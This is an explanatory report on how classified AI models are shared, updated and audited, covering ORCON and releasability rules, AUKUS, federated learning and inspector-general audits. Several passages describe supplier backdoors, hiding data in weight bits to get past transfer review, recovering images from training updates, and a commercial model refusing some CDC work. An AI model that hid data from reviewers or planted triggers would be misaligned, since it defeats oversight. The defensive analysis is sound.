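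After a year of tests, NNSA drew up a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic, which used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. To protect NNSA's secrets and the conversations of Anthropic's users, they tested the classifier on artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). NNSA checked the results, and Anthropic revised the classifier in response.

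When Anthropic announced the filter in August 2025, it reported that the classifier had caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the prompts were harmful:

share harmful = (1 − 0.962) / (1 − 0.948) ≈ 0.73

If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4 per cent of harmless conversations would have a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of those 80. Real conversations about nuclear weapons are rare, so even a low error rate could produce many more false alarms than correct flags.

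Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on some of Claude's real conversations. Events in the Middle East had led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these discussions. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running.

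Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, called the company's promise "security theater". She argued that the classifier was moot if Claude had never had access to nuclear secrets. Her objection is weaker if a model can do more than repeat secrets from its training data, such as combine public facts into something secret or help a user with the many unclassified steps of a weapons project. Either way, the project shows that an agency can pass on some of its expertise without giving a company its secrets.

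NNSA's experts decided what they could safely write down, and the company built its tool from that. NNSA did not downgrade a trained model to achieve this. It is unclear whether any government has ever done so. An agency that downgraded a model for use on its own networks would have little reason to announce it.

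## Who can a classified model be shared with?

A classified model can usually be shared only with people who are allowed to see all the secret data used to train it. Each source of training data can have its own list of permitted recipients, and the model may go only to those on every list. A model trained on data from many sources may therefore have very few possible recipients, even if each list is long.

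### Other agencies

An agency that wants a copy of the launcher detector needs a computer approved for the detector's classification level, and analysts with the right clearance, compartments and need-to-know. Need-to-know is hard to apply to weights. A naval analyst who watches one stretch of coast needs to see reports on that coast, and an agency can send only those reports, but it can't send only the part of the detector that came from pictures of the coast. Someone has to decide whether using the detector amounts to seeing all its training images. Using a language model comes much closer to seeing its training data if the model can reproduce the reports it was trained on.

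American intelligence agencies can also control information after sharing it by marking it ORCON, for "originator controlled". Under ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls*, recipients may share ORCON information within their own organisation and with its headquarters, but they need the originating agency's advance permission to send it further. A product that uses such information "in whole or in part" may go only to the information's original recipients, unless the originator approves others.

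Suppose the detector's engineers train it on 5,000 satellite images that the army, navy and air force may all have. They add 50 photographs taken by agents, which a second agency sent under ORCON to the engineers and the army only. The army can have the finished model, but the navy and air force need the second agency's consent. Without it, the engineers would have to train another version that leaves the photographs out. If *Rᵢ* is the set of permitted recipients for item *i*, then:

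*recipients*(*M*) = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *Rₙ*

A refusal becomes more likely as more agencies contribute data. If twelve agencies contribute and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of approving a request, the chance that all twelve approve is 0.95¹², or about 54 per cent.

The second agency also has little reason to agree, because the navy would get the benefit, while the agency would lose an agent if the model leaked. ODNI's guidance is meant to address this. The originator must weigh the benefits of sharing against the risks and answer within three days or justify a delay, which should generally not exceed seven days. Urgent requests need an answer within 24 hours. The originator must explain a refusal in writing, and the requesting agency can ultimately appeal to the Director of National Intelligence. Originators can also approve further recipients in advance, so it makes sense for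 engineers to ask before they start training.

ODNI wrote these rules for analytic products, such as intelligence reports, and it is unclear whether they cover weights. The engineers could argue that a detector unable to reproduce any photograph does not incorporate one. The second agency could reply that its photographs changed the weights. Another rule, which is even harder to apply, bars recipients from taking investigative, operational or legal action based on ORCON information without permission. If the army wants to attack a launcher that the detector found, nobody can say whether the detection depended on the agents' photographs.

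Two presidents have tried to make models easier to share within the government. In the October 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI*, President Biden told defence and intelligence agencies to revise their policies to account for problems with classification and compartments. The memorandum also warned that a model trained on classified data might reveal the data on a network where it is not allowed.

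President Trump replaced that memorandum in June 2026. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), defence, energy and intelligence chiefs had 120 days, until early October, to start "joint AI data and model exchanges". Staff are supposed to have access to these exchanges from several separately protected networks. Agencies must also make customised models available across the national security agencies where possible. The published text does not mention originator control or compartments, and it leaves agencies' legal powers unchanged. An exchange could therefore list a model that most of its users are not allowed to download. The president also ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues, which may contain more detailed rules.

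### Allied governments

American officials use releasability markings to show which countries may receive a secret. "REL TO USA, AUS, GBR" means that Australia and Britain may have it. "DISPLAY ONLY" lets the listed countries see the information without keeping a copy. NOFORN prohibits release to foreigners "in any form" without the originator's permission, so it is hard to argue that a model's weights are exempt.

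ODNI (2021) released a manual, after a freedom of information request, with rules for marking a document whose paragraphs have different lists. The document may go only to countries that appear on all of them. Suppose engineers train a model on one dataset that the United States may share with Britain and Australia and another that it may share with Canada:

{US, UK, Australia} ∩ {US, Canada} = {US}

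No foreign country is on both lists, so the model is NOFORN under the same rule. The table shows how the manual's rules apply to other combinations.

| First dataset | Second dataset | Foreign countries that may have the model |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Australia | Canada | None |
| UK, Australia | UK, Canada | UK |
| All Five Eyes partners | UK, France | UK |
| UK, Australia | NOFORN | None |
| UK, Australia | No releasability marking | None |

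The result in the first row may seem absurd, since Britain, Australia and Canada already share a lot of intelligence with one another. The originator of the second dataset could fix it by adding Britain and Australia to its list. If the originator refuses, the engineers could train a separate model on each dataset, send each one to the countries on its list and keep the combined model for American use. The allies' models would then be trained on less data.

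An ally that contributes data can also block release. ODNI's guidance allows agencies to use ORCON when a foreign government requires it as a condition of sharing information. If Australia supplied some of the detector's images on those terms, the United States would need Australia's permission to give the model to Canada.

In the 2024 memorandum, Biden asked officials to deal with barriers to sharing models with allies and to study which countries could develop AI jointly with the United States. Trump has since replaced that memorandum, and the public text of the replacement has no similar instruction. In it, he asks the State Department for a strategy to work with allies on threats from foreign AI. That work could include sharing American intelligence findings.

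### The AUKUS submarine-hunting algorithms

The best public example of allies sharing military AI comes from AUKUS, a defence partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All three fly the P-8, an aircraft that hunts submarines by dropping floating sensors called sonobuoys. According to Breaking Defense's *P-8 ‘trilateral algorithm’ to hit field this year* (2024), sonobuoy data is highly sensitive even within the Five Eyes, because it reveals what a country can detect, where its buoys are and what it is tracking.

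In December 2023, the British defence laboratory Dstl (2023) announced that British-supplied algorithms had processed data on American patrol aircraft for the first time. The following May, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who managed its AUKUS work, told Breaking Defense that a jointly developed algorithm would let each AUKUS country process data from the others' sonobuoys. The partners planned to put it into service by the end of 2024.

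The Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025) describes the first flight of an AI system on an Australian P-8, during a 2025 exercise. The three countries had pooled resources to develop several algorithms and machine-learning models for undersea data, and they tested new versions against each other. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Boeing P-8* (2026) is a written answer to Parliament from that June, in which the minister Luke Pollard said the algorithms would fly on British P-8s in the future. Until then, Britain was receiving data, insights and lessons from its partners' use of them. Pollard did not say why Britain was later, so his answer is not evidence that secrecy caused the delay.

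The public accounts often use the word "algorithm", which could mean code, weights or both. They also don't give the models' classification or identify whose data trained them. An American model can process Australian sonobuoy data without having trained on it, so the three countries may have shared data and working software without combining their secrets in one set of weights.

AUKUS trials on land more clearly involved the exchange of trained models. US Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial* (2023) describes an April 2023 test in England in which drones looked for military targets in a realistic setting. The three countries exchanged AI models and retrained them while the drones were in flight. They also aimed to share the data behind the models.

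By June 2026 the AUKUS partners had tested early versions of an "AI Toolbox" for training, retraining and sharing models, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS* (2026). The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes an experiment on Salisbury Plain with up to six drones at a time. Hing-Wah Kwok, of the department's science and technology group, said the partners could retrain models in the field and quickly exchange them using common technical standards.

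These trials show that allied forces can exchange and use model weights. They are weaker evidence that the allies can share models trained on secrets, because an army can photograph its own vehicles in a wood without revealing an intelligence source. The organisers have not said whether the training data was classified.

The countries signed an agreement on joint AI development in 2024, but the public descriptions of it cover its aims, not who owns the results. That May, Horowitz had acknowledged that the partners were still working out who would own data and development rights, and what would happen if one country left a project. A country that leaves can ask for its data files back, but the others would still have models trained on that data.

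### Export controls on unclassified models

Sending an unclassified model abroad may still require a licence. The US State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military equipment and the unclassified software and technical data for it. Showing such a file to a foreign engineer in an American company's own office can count as an export.

Whether ITAR covers an item depends largely on what the item is for, while classification depends on the harm its disclosure would do. A base model that anyone can download generally falls outside ITAR because it is already public. A cloud detector for weather forecasting probably falls outside it too, although separate controls on civilian technology could apply. A launcher detector trained only on press photographs might contain no secrets, but ITAR could still cover it if engineers designed it for a weapon system or military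 intelligence.

Breaking Defense reported in May 2024 that many people saw ITAR as an obstacle to AUKUS. The State Department had just missed a deadline to certify that British and Australian export controls were comparable to American ones. It certified both countries that August and exempted much of their defence trade with the United States from licensing. The exemption applies only to approved organisations and excludes a list of sensitive technologies. It also doesn't change who a model can be released to, so weights marked NOFORN still couldn't be shared with foreign nationals.

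### Companies that own the base model

The most complicated case is a commercial model whose weights are a trade secret, which a government then fine-tunes on state secrets. The Pentagon was planning this in March 2026. Company staff with suitable clearances might see the secret data in rare cases, according to *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, beSpacific's extract from an MIT Technology Review report.

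The company could keep such cases rare by having its engineers write the training program outside the data centre and test it on artificial data. Government staff would run it on the real data. But if the detector kept mistaking fuel tankers for launchers, an engineer might have to look at the images to find out why. Foreign engineers could not help if the images were NOFORN, even if they had built the base model. An engineer who did help might later go back to commercial work. They couldn't take any files, but they would remember which training methods had worked and what the model had failed to recognise. A classification guide would need to cover those lessons too.

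The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, but published accounts of the plan do not say who would own the fine-tuned weights, which combine the company's base weights with changes from training on the government's data. The government can classify a file it does not own, so a company could have commercial rights in weights that its own staff are not allowed to open.

The government's rights could also be limited. ODNI's manual includes a marking called PROPIN for trade secrets that companies supply in confidence. Staff may not send PROPIN information outside the federal government or to any contractor, even one who works inside the government, without permission from both the company and the agency that originated the intelligence. If an agency applied this marking to the fine-tuned weights, it could not give them to Australia without the company's consent, even if every source of secret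 data had agreed.

The company could not take back the fine-tuned weights when the contract ended, because it could subtract its own base weights to get Δ, the changes made by fine-tuning. The agency would have to guard or destroy the file, and the company might have no way to check which the agency had done.

Storing Δ in a separate add-on file makes the division cleaner. The government could keep that file and delete its copy of the base model, but the add-on works properly only with the base model it was trained for. An agency that fine-tunes a model with public weights can keep both, if the licence allows it.

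Published terms deal more with how models are used than with who owns the weights. In his June memorandum, Trump told agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can switch off, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. A company therefore has to negotiate any limits before it delivers the model. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described one such limit. He said the Pentagon would use the company's tools for classified work only on cloud networks and not on edge servers, which are local machines closer to where the work happens. This limit should also leave fewer places where someone could steal the weights.

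### Sharing without handing over the weights

If a government can't release a model, it can send an ally the training code and advice, and the ally can train its own version on its own data. This avoids combining the two countries' secrets. It works only if the ally has suitable data, and the code can still reveal secrets. For example, if the program has a category for one rare type of launcher, the ally can infer that the government has pictures of it.

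Another option is query access, in which the ally sends images to the owner's computer and gets back the detector's boxes. The owner keeps the weights, but the ally reveals where it is looking. The ally can also use the answers to train a copy of the detector. At 1,000 images a day, it would have 365,000 labelled examples after a year, 73 times as many as the original training set. Australia's security manual recommends limiting queries and hiding confidence scores, which would make copying harder.

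An agency that gives others query access to a model still needs permission to release the model's answers. If an American intelligence agency found that a detector trained on NOFORN images could reveal them, the detector's answers would by default be NOFORN too. Query access is more practical when the agency finds that the model could not reveal its training data and an official has approved the answers for release.

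Countries could also train a model jointly through federated learning, the weight-averaging method in the nuclear laboratories' prototype. Biden's 2024 memorandum called for an Energy Department pilot project on federated training for very large models. If the United States and Australia were the only partners, either could work out the other's weights by doubling the average and subtracting its own. More partners would make it harder to separate the contributions. Partners can also use secure aggregation, in which each adds random numbers to its weights before sending them, chosen so that they cancel out in the total. The computer that does the averaging then never receives any country's real weights. With only two partners, though, each could still work out the other's weights from the average.

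A single training update can even contain an exact image. Suppose the first layer of a model multiplies each pixel *xⱼ* by a weight *wᵢⱼ* and adds a constant *bᵢ*, which is also learned in training. If *dᵢ* is the slope of the loss with respect to the result, the slopes for the weight and the constant are:

∂*L*/∂*wᵢⱼ* = *dᵢ* × *xⱼ*, and ∂*L*/∂*bᵢ* = *dᵢ*

Anyone who sees both slopes can divide the first by the second to get the pixel's value, as long as *dᵢ* is not zero. Slopes of 0.3 and 0.5, for example, give 0.6. Repeating this for every pixel recovers the whole image. Real updates are usually safer because they mix many images and many training steps, and most image recognisers use the same weights across different parts of an image. Partners can reduce the risk further by exchanging weights only after long rounds of training, or by adding noise as in differential privacy.

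Joint training lets each country keep its original images, but the releasability rules still apply. If the Americans train their copy on NOFORN images, the weights they send to the partners would seem to be NOFORN as well under the inheritance rule. The images' originators would have to agree to release the weights while still withholding the images. They would have a better case for releasing a detector trained on thousands of similar pictures than a language model trained on secret reports.

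## How are classified models updated?

An update usually starts outside the secret network, when a developer publishes a better base model. Engineers copy the model to the secret network, fine-tune it there and test the result before analysts get it. They can send very little back to the developer.

Suppose the launcher detector has been in service for a year when a new public image-recognition model appears that is better at spotting small objects. The engineers can't add their old fine-tuning to it, because weights in the same positions have different functions in the new model, so they have to train the new model on the Secret images.

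### Moving the new model up

The engineers first fine-tune the new model on commercial satellite images, on an unclassified network, to see whether it is worth moving to the secret network. If it is, they arrange a cross-domain transfer, the controlled movement of files between networks of different classification. The file contains no secrets at this stage, so the danger is that it could contain code that attacks the secret network, or that someone has tampered with the model.

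Little public guidance exists on this step. The closest seems to be general advice on generative AI systems from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. ANSSI recommends storing models in a format that keeps the weights strictly separate from executable code, such as safetensors, and forbidding formats such as pickle. Opening a pickle file can run code contained in it, so a file that appears to hold only weights could install a hostile program. If the developer publishes only a pickle file, engineers can convert it on an isolated, unclassified machine and transfer the converted copy to the classified system.

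ANSSI also recommends protecting the integrity of model files and checking regularly that nobody has altered them. For training data, it suggests comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file, or digital signatures, and the same methods work for weights. An attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash printed beside it. A signature is safer because only the holder of the developer's private key can produce it. Converting the file changes its hash, so the engineers have to record a new one and confirm that both versions give the same answers on a set of test images.

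Some secret networks receive files through a data diode, a device that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. This stops secrets from leaking out during the transfer, but the receiving computer can't send back a request for a damaged section. Engineers on the secret network compare the received file's hash with the original's and repeat the whole transfer if they differ.

These checks prove that the ministry has the file the developer signed, but not that the model is harmless. ANSSI warns that an untrusted supplier can train a model to react unexpectedly to a particular query, which is known as a backdoor. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find one. If the trigger in a language model is a phrase of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possible phrases, and a tester who tried a million at random would have a one in ten billion chance of finding it. In the launcher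 detector, the trigger might be a painted pattern that makes the model ignore any vehicle carrying it. ANSSI suggests auditing a third party's model or keeping it out of critical applications.

### Training, testing and approval

On the secret network, the engineers fine-tune the new model on the 5,000 Secret images. They then run it on Secret images that neither version was trained on and compare its results with the old detector's. Engineers call this a regression test because it checks whether anything has got worse. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on defence AI, treats modification as part of an AI system's life cycle and has a section on verification and validation.

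An average can hide a regression. The table shows hypothetical results for 1,000 launchers.

| Launchers in the test | Old detector found | New detector found |
|---|---|---|
| 800 in the open | 760 | 784 |
| 200 under netting | 80 | 60 |
| All 1,000 | 840 | 844 |

The new detector finds four more launchers overall but misses a quarter of the covered ones that its predecessor would have caught, on balance. To check that this isn't luck, the engineers look only at the covered launchers on which the two versions disagree. Suppose the old detector alone found 30 and the new one alone found 10. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be:

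2 × [C(40, 0) + C(40, 1) + … + C(40, 10)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.002

C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* disagreements out of 40. A chance of about two in a thousand is good evidence that the new detector is worse under netting. The ministry could delay the update, or run both versions until the engineers fix the problem.

One of the few public accounts of how updates work on American military systems is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which describes Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's language model for national security users. The description relies on evidence from Anthropic that the government did not rebut. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, its weights stay fixed and Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. Anthropic can't patch the model as a software company patches a program, so it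 trains a complete replacement. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before the Pentagon approves it for operations. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its behaviour with baseline models and with people's responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, though it responds to feedback.

### Why retraining reopens the classification question

A classification decision covers a model trained on particular data, and an update often changes that data, so ANSSI's advice to reconsider access rights at every retraining applies. Over a year, the analysts might correct 3,000 of the detector's mistakes, and the corrections would make excellent training examples. But if 40 of them came from analysts who had checked the detector against the agents' photographs in compartment B, a model trained on all 3,000 might have to go into that compartment too. Most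 of the analysts who made the corrections could then lose access to the detector.

The starting point matters as well. If the engineers continue training the old detector, the new version inherits the classification of everything the old one learned from, including images they have since dropped:

*data*(new version) = *data*(old version) ∪ *data*(added this year)

If engineers start from the new public model, only the images they use this time count towards the detector's restrictions. They can therefore use an update to the base model to remove unwanted restrictions. For example, if an ally has withdrawn permission for 300 of its images, the engineers can leave them out and produce a detector that was never trained on them. This is more dependable than trying to remove the secrets from a trained model.

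A new base model can also invalidate old evidence. ICD 505, an American intelligence directive, requires agencies to judge whether an AI could reveal its secret data. Tests that recovered nothing from last year's detector are weak evidence about a successor with ten times as many weights, which could store more of each image. Even if the training images are the same, the successor may also be so much better at finding launchers that its capabilities justify a higher classification.

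An updated model could reach users before anyone reviews it. The DoD guide to AI cybersecurity recommends reviews at least at every re-authorization, but a new model can typically be added to an approved system without re-authorization. A ministry would be safer if every retraining request listed the new data, the starting weights and the intended users, and a classification officer had to approve the request before training began.

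ANSSI strongly recommends against retraining a model while it is in live use. Engineers should retrain it in a separate environment and send it through testing and deployment again. They might do this every month, or when performance falls below a set threshold, or when the old training data is no longer relevant. Retraining usually repeats only the fine-tuning, so it need not be slow.

If the detector learned during live use, there would also be no fixed version to test or classify. A model that adjusted its weights after each of 200 corrections a day would change 200 times between officials approving it on Monday morning and Tuesday morning. An adversary could also park decoys where the satellite would see them, hoping that analysts would accept them as launchers and teach the detector the wrong shape. Offline training gives engineers time to find the decoys and remove them from the training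 data.

### Why lessons rarely come back down

The developers of the public model would benefit from knowing where it fails. So would the ministry, because otherwise the next base model may have the same weakness and the ministry's engineers will have to fix it again. But the fine-tuned weights are Secret, and moving a file from a secret network to an unclassified one requires a review to make sure it contains no secrets.

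Nobody can usefully read a model's weights the way a reviewer reads a ten-page report. No single weight would reveal a secret, and reading one per second without a break would take 289 days for the detector's 25 million weights and about 222 years for a language model with 7 billion.

Someone could also hide a secret in the weights. If the file uses 32 bits for each weight, changing the last bit alters the number by at most about one part in eight million, which has almost no effect on the detector's answers. The last bits of all 25 million weights could hold five complete satellite images of 5 million bits each. A transfer program could erase this hidden data by overwriting the last bits with random values, but this would not remove what the model learned from its training.

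It is easier to send the developers a description of the problem at a lower classification. If the software crashes on images of a certain size, the engineers can reproduce the fault with random pixels and send those. Recognition failures are more sensitive. "The model misses launchers under this netting" is Secret. The engineers could instead write "please improve recognition of partly hidden vehicles", which reveals little because a car-park operator might ask for the same thing, but is less useful to the developers. Twenty such vague requests in a year could still show an observer what the ministry is looking for, so someone has to review them together as a compilation.

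Companies that supply language models face the same barrier. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot see the prompts that Pentagon staff enter. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores either. Unclassified systems are easier to fix. In 2025, Anthropic's ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with its partners and the government to resolve it.

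### How far behind are classified versions?

No government appears to publish the delay between a model's public release and its classified version. OpenAI publicly released o3 in April 2025, and Los Alamos had it on a classified network about four months later, which gives a rough measure. Not all of that time was a security delay, since the laboratory's scientists were already using the model for other research.

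If a developer releases a model every three months and each takes four months to reach the classified network, analysts there will always be one or two versions behind the public. Fine-tuning on secret data would add to the wait, since it can't begin until the base model has arrived.

The age of the model is only part of the gap. An American official told Vincent in September 2026 that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features missing from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, which could not build agents or work inside an email inbox. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that installing the latest weights alone would not close the gap.

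### The Pentagon's move off Anthropic's models

Changing suppliers involves the same basic steps as an update, replacing the model and testing the result, but it can take much longer. On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon and similar agencies had six months to phase them out. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove the products from all systems and networks by 1 September, 180 days later.

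The war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order, made this harder. In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Much of the work involved Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which Palantir runs. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a repost of a BBC report, says staff used Maven to organise satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data into Claude and other language models to identify possible targets. They also used it to write one-page briefs for commanders. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University,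 said the time it took to remove Claude showed that such models are "not just plug and play".

No public account lists what the contractors had to rebuild. With a language model, rebuilding typically includes rewriting the standing instructions, checking that other programs can still read the model's answers and repeating the tests. ANSSI recommends that organisations always keep a way to do their work without AI in case the system fails. This would also help during a change of supplier.

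Accounts of the transition's pace differ. On 10 September, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the remaining tenth of the overall transition would finish by the end of the month. He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both, though he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had a reason to present the move as a success. The BBC's sources said Claude was still in use in late September for intelligence work and operations against Iran. Both accounts could be right if this use was outside Maven.

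The Pentagon finished the move about five weeks after the six-month deadline, by its own account. On 5 October, 220 days after Trump's order, an official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", and a spokesperson repeated this in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The department did not explain the delay. Besides the war and the technical work, it faced some legal uncertainty because a court in California had suspended part of the government's action by late March.

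### Two rulings on a supplier's influence

The court cases concern the risk that the supplier itself might make a model behave in ways the customer does not want. File checks can't remove this risk. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both decisions.

In the California case, the government's argument shifted towards updates. On 17 March, Michael said in a court statement that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during a military operation. A week later, he submitted another that dealt only with the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might deliver an update it had deliberately "poisoned".

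Judge Rita Lin rejected this on 27 August. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She wrote that many defence suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update, and that the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's records also did not explain why the Pentagon's own tests would miss a problem. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process.

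A month later, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court said the law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing work for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work as needed.

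Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block work the department considered necessary and authorised, as Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the majority reconciled its ruling with Lin's by noting that the law in her case required an adversary, which implies malice, while the law in the Washington case also applies to a supplier with "noble intentions". The courts disagreed more directly about free speech. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

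The appeals court's concern has a technical basis. A developer determines much of a model's behaviour before delivery, and a matching hash confirms only that the customer received the model unaltered. The facts of this case are less clear-cut. The refusals the CDC encountered came from the commercial model, not Claude Gov. Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance were contract terms that, on the evidence before Lin, it had no technical means of enforcing. Claude Gov included some of Anthropic's safety training, but other major developers also train their models to refuse certain requests. If such training is enough to make a supplier a risk, the Pentagon could apply the same reasoning to its replacements for Claude.

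Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models could not handle some uses safely and reliably, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's argument that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

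In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the September ruling allows the Pentagon to keep excluding Claude. Lin noted that the Pentagon is free to choose its own AI suppliers, so a victory for Anthropic would not necessarily bring Claude back.

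## Who can audit a classified model?

Inspectors general, some congressional committees and, within limits, the US Government Accountability Office can examine secret AI programmes. But to measure how well a model works, an auditor also needs engineers and test images, and the programme that built the model has most of them. The public usually learns that an audit took place but sees only a few sentences on its findings.

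### What an auditor needs

An auditor of the launcher detector would want to know whether it finds launchers and whether anyone could extract secrets from it. The table lists the evidence on both questions.

| Evidence | What an auditor can check with it | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Whether an attacker could recover training data | Secret |
| Query access | How often the detector errs on images the auditor picks | Secret if the images are Secret or the answers reveal weaknesses |
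| Training data records | Whether the sources, permissions and markings are in order | Usually Secret |
| Test sets | Whether the tests covered snow, netting and rare vehicles | Secret for the satellite images |
| Logs | What analysts asked and when they overruled the detector | Secret, because they show where the ministry is looking |
| Incident reports | What went wrong and whether anyone fixed it | Secret if they reveal a weakness |

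Even when a model's weights are classified, the date of its last test and the name of the responsible office can often stay unclassified, depending on the programme's security classification guide.

An auditor can measure a model's accuracy by querying it, but checking for memorised data also requires the weights, because fine-tuning can extract text that ordinary queries do not.

Test images are harder to get than permission to run the model. For 95 per cent confidence, the number an auditor needs is roughly:

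*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the expected hit rate and *d* is the acceptable margin of error. If the detector finds about 40 per cent of launchers under netting, an auditor needs about 369 pictures of netted launchers to measure that rate to within 5 percentage points. With 25 pictures, the margin is 19 points. An auditor can't take pictures from a secret satellite, so the pictures probably have to come from the programme, whose engineers may have used the same ones to train the detector.

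### How an error rate helps an enemy hide

Suppose the ministry published the detector's hit rates, which are 95 per cent in the open and 40 per cent under netting. An army with 20 launchers would learn that a satellite pass should miss one of them if all are in the open and 12 if all are netted.

Publishing only the average is safer, but it can still reveal the weakness. Suppose the ministry announces an overall hit rate of 84 per cent, a contractor's brochure gives the 95 per cent figure for open ground, and an official mentions that a fifth of the test launchers were under netting. The hit rate *x* under netting is then:

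*x* = (0.84 − 0.8 × 0.95) / 0.2 = 0.40

Each of the three numbers looks harmless alone, so this is a small case of compilation. If the ministry announced only that the detector met its requirement, an enemy would learn much less, but taxpayers couldn't tell whether the requirement was 90 or 50 per cent.

### The programme's own testers

A programme's testers have the best access. They can use the weights and the secret images, question the engineers and repeat their tests after each update. But they may be under pressure to find the system ready.

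Congress created a more independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to check major American weapons. In March 2026 the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had halved the office's staff, according to an article that SoylentNews reposted. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* describes a January 2026 Pentagon strategy that requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release and lets a board waive testing requirements not set by law. The commentary argues that operators will stop trusting models whose failures nobody has identified.

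### Inspectors general

Inspectors general are watchdogs inside government agencies who also report to Congress. The Pentagon's inspector general may have access to any staff and materials the office judges necessary, under the law cited in the office's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). The defence secretary can stop an inquiry into sensitive operations or intelligence, but Congress has to be told.

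Inspectors general have produced the best-known audits of secret American AI. In 2022, those of the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) examined how the NSA used AI in intercepting communications. According to the summary in NSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023), the agency had begun to use AI in its operations but needed a better inventory of its AI capabilities and clearer rules for documenting them. The NSA did not refuse or delay access to any records in the six months the report covers.

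The second audit concerned Maven, the closest real counterpart to the launcher detector. Maven began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images, took over that part of Maven in 2022. In February 2026 the NGA's and the Pentagon's inspectors general reported on how well the agency had absorbed it. According to NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), they found significant progress but no formal process for prioritising and standardising Maven's AI capabilities.

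The NGA's public summary gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate. The full report is classified and may contain them, although its stated objective was to assess Maven's integration and delivery to users. The Department of War OIG's public listing, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, withholds the audit's single recommendation as classified, but the NGA's summary prints what appears to be the same recommendation, which is to write down a process for fielding and maintaining Maven. Outsiders know even less about three reviews that the NGA's inspector general had under way in March 2026, including one on support for targeting, because their objectives are classified.

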